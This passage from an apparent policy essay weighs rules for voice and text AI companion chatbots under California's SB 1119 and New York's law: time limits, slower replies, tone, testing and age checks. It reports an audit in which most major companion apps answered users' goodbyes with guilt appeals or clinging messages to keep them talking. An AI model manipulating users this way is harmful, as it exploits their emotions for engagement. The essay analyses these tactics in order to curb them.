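Someone who uses a companion in every spare moment resembles the second user more than the first. Jean Booth texted her scammer throughout the day, so a three-hour reminder might never have appeared. A daily limit would catch this pattern. The session limit is easier to evade because the definitions in SB 1119 don't specify how long a pause must last before a new session begins.

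Time is also harder to measure in text than in speech. The OpenAI and MIT trial counted each long gap between messages as 15 seconds. If a company used that formula, a child who took two minutes over every message could type for 16 hours before reaching a two-hour limit. Counting all the time the app is open would solve this, but it would also count the time when a child left the app open during dinner.

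SB 1119 deletes the old three-hour reminder for minors. Its replacement starts on 1 July 2027, but the bill does not delay the deletion, which may leave a gap in the first half of 2027.

### Shorter and slower replies

Limiting the length and speed of an AI's replies is meant to offset its ability to produce more text, faster, than a person can. In the experiment with debating champions, this removed the AI's lead over the coached humans. Neither California's nor New York's companion law sets such a limit. A limit would probably do little about romance scams or companion apps, which don't rely on dense arguments.

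A delay on its own could backfire, because longer waits made answers seem more thoughtful in Tan and colleagues' experiment. Making fewer claims per reply would be safer.

Designers have other ways to make people stop and think. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) lists several, including a screen that gradually darkens after long use, a prompt after 20 minutes that asks whether to continue, and an assistant that withholds its suggestion until the user has made a decision. The darkening screen wouldn't work in a phone call, but the other two are easy to adapt to voice. A voice assistant can ask whether the user wants to continue, or ask what they think before giving its own answer.

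An on-screen transcript of a spoken chatbot would help listeners check what they heard, but it would also let them take in the argument faster. Showing the transcript only after the conversation would let them check the claims without taking in more of them per minute.

### When the tone carries the feeling

Companion apps sometimes manipulate users' emotions to keep them talking. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit in which five of six major apps responded to goodbyes with manipulative messages, such as appeals to guilt or descriptions of physically holding the user back. These tactics significantly increased engagement in an experiment.

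*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* recommends that chatbots for teenagers stay warm but never express jealousy, neediness or distress when a user leaves. It also recommends letting users delete memories or end the relationship without pressure. This seems sensible, since a teenager can enjoy a kind reply without feeling responsible for the chatbot's happiness.

A rule against making users feel guilty for leaving is harder to enforce when an AI companion has a voice. "All right, talk tomorrow" is harmless as text, but a companion can say it with a catch in its voice that makes the user feel cruel for leaving, and software that checks only the transcript would miss this.

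New York's new law may restrict a chatbot's tone of voice more than California's SB 1119 does, depending on how courts read the two laws. SB 1119 requires reasonable measures against "claiming" that a chatbot is capable of emotion, which seems to refer to words. New York's law bans outputs "suggesting" that it experiences human emotions, and a sob or a sigh could suggest that without any claim.

It is uncertain how much such limits would reduce attachment. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, outcomes did not differ significantly between the expressive and restrained voices. If attachment peaks at moderate warmth, as Kirk and colleagues' results suggest, toning down an extremely warm chatbot could make users more attached. There is better evidence for banning chatbots from making users feel guilty for saying goodbye than for making companions colder in general.

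### Testing the voice as well as the words

Developers have begun to test voice separately, as OpenAI did for persuasion with GPT-4o and for emotional reliance with GPT-Live. Another useful test would change only the voice. Researchers could record the same goodbye in cheerful, flat and wounded tones and ask listeners how guilty they feel about hanging up. A text-only test would give all three recordings the same score. Avatars would need a separate test, since a wounded expression can accompany a cheerful sentence.

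SB 1119 may push companies towards such tests, because it requires them to assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. Substantial modifications include any update that materially changes how the chatbot functions or performs, which probably covers a new voice mode. But the law allows one assessment for a "comparable set" of chatbots, so a company could argue that its typed and spoken versions are comparable. Independent auditors will have to decide whether to accept that argument, and their reports will be confidential.

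### Checking identity outside the conversation

No label or test will help against someone who lies about who they are, and a video call is less reassuring than it was before synthetic faces. A check outside the conversation doesn't depend on how realistic the voice is. If a caller sounds like your grandson and needs bail money, you can hang up and call him on the number you already have. A scammer who has cloned his voice would also need to control his phone to answer.

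This works only when the supposed caller is someone you can already reach. Jean Booth's only number for Donnie was the one he gave her, and calling it would have reached the same scammer. With a new online partner, the closest substitutes are searching for the photographs elsewhere and meeting in person before sending any money. Even then, confirming the partner's identity can't establish that their affection is sincere.

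The European guidelines propose that AI agents carry verifiable credentials and disclose whom they act for. Credentials would help people trust honest agents at first, but would help expose dishonest ones only after most honest agents had them. Suppose 100 honest agents and 100 fraudulent ones contact people, and only honest agents have credentials. If ten honest agents have them, 190 agents lack them, and 53% of those are fraudulent. If 90 honest agents have them, 110 agents lack them, and 91% of those are fraudulent.

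### What the restrictions cost

For people who are blind, have dyslexia or can't easily use a keyboard, voice may be the only practical way to use a chatbot. A time limit also gives them fewer words than it gives people who read, since at ordinary speeds someone can hear about 9,000 words in an hour or read about 14,000. A company that removes its voice mode to avoid the extra testing would make its product worse for these users without necessarily reducing anyone's attachment.

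New York's ban on "unsafe" features could also remove useful ones. It prohibits chatbots from using information about a minor's health or personal matters from an earlier session, or from more than twelve hours before. Read literally, this would stop a chatbot from considering a 15-year-old's nut allergy when it suggests a recipe, or from taking into account that the teenager talked about wanting to die in an earlier session. California also turns off memory by default for minors, but makes an exception for information needed to keep a child safe, which seems a better rule.

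The law also restricts unsolicited questions about a minor's emotions. That would stop a companion chatbot from prying, but also from asking whether a teenager had been nervous in an exam. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an earlier version would in effect ban minors from essential tools. The council had an interest in defeating the bill, but the final definition still covers general-purpose chatbots that many teenagers use for homework. The law affects adults too, because companies must check users' ages before offering them the features banned for minors. Companies must provide at least one method that doesn't use government identification or that keeps the user anonymous, and they must delete the data afterwards.

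Limits on warmth may take away support that people value. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), one user credited chatbots with helping to manage depression and loneliness. Another called them an unhealthy way to cope and described getting so attached that they talked to chatbots for hours. A rule that makes every companion more distant would help the second user but deprive the first of support.

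Sudden changes can themselves cause distress, as they did for the Replika users described in *Irresponsible Counselors*. On 1 January 2027, some teenagers in New York may find that a companion they have talked to for a year no longer remembers them or calls itself their friend. Companies could warn them, let them save their conversations and tell them where to find human support. This would cost little compared with building the age checks.
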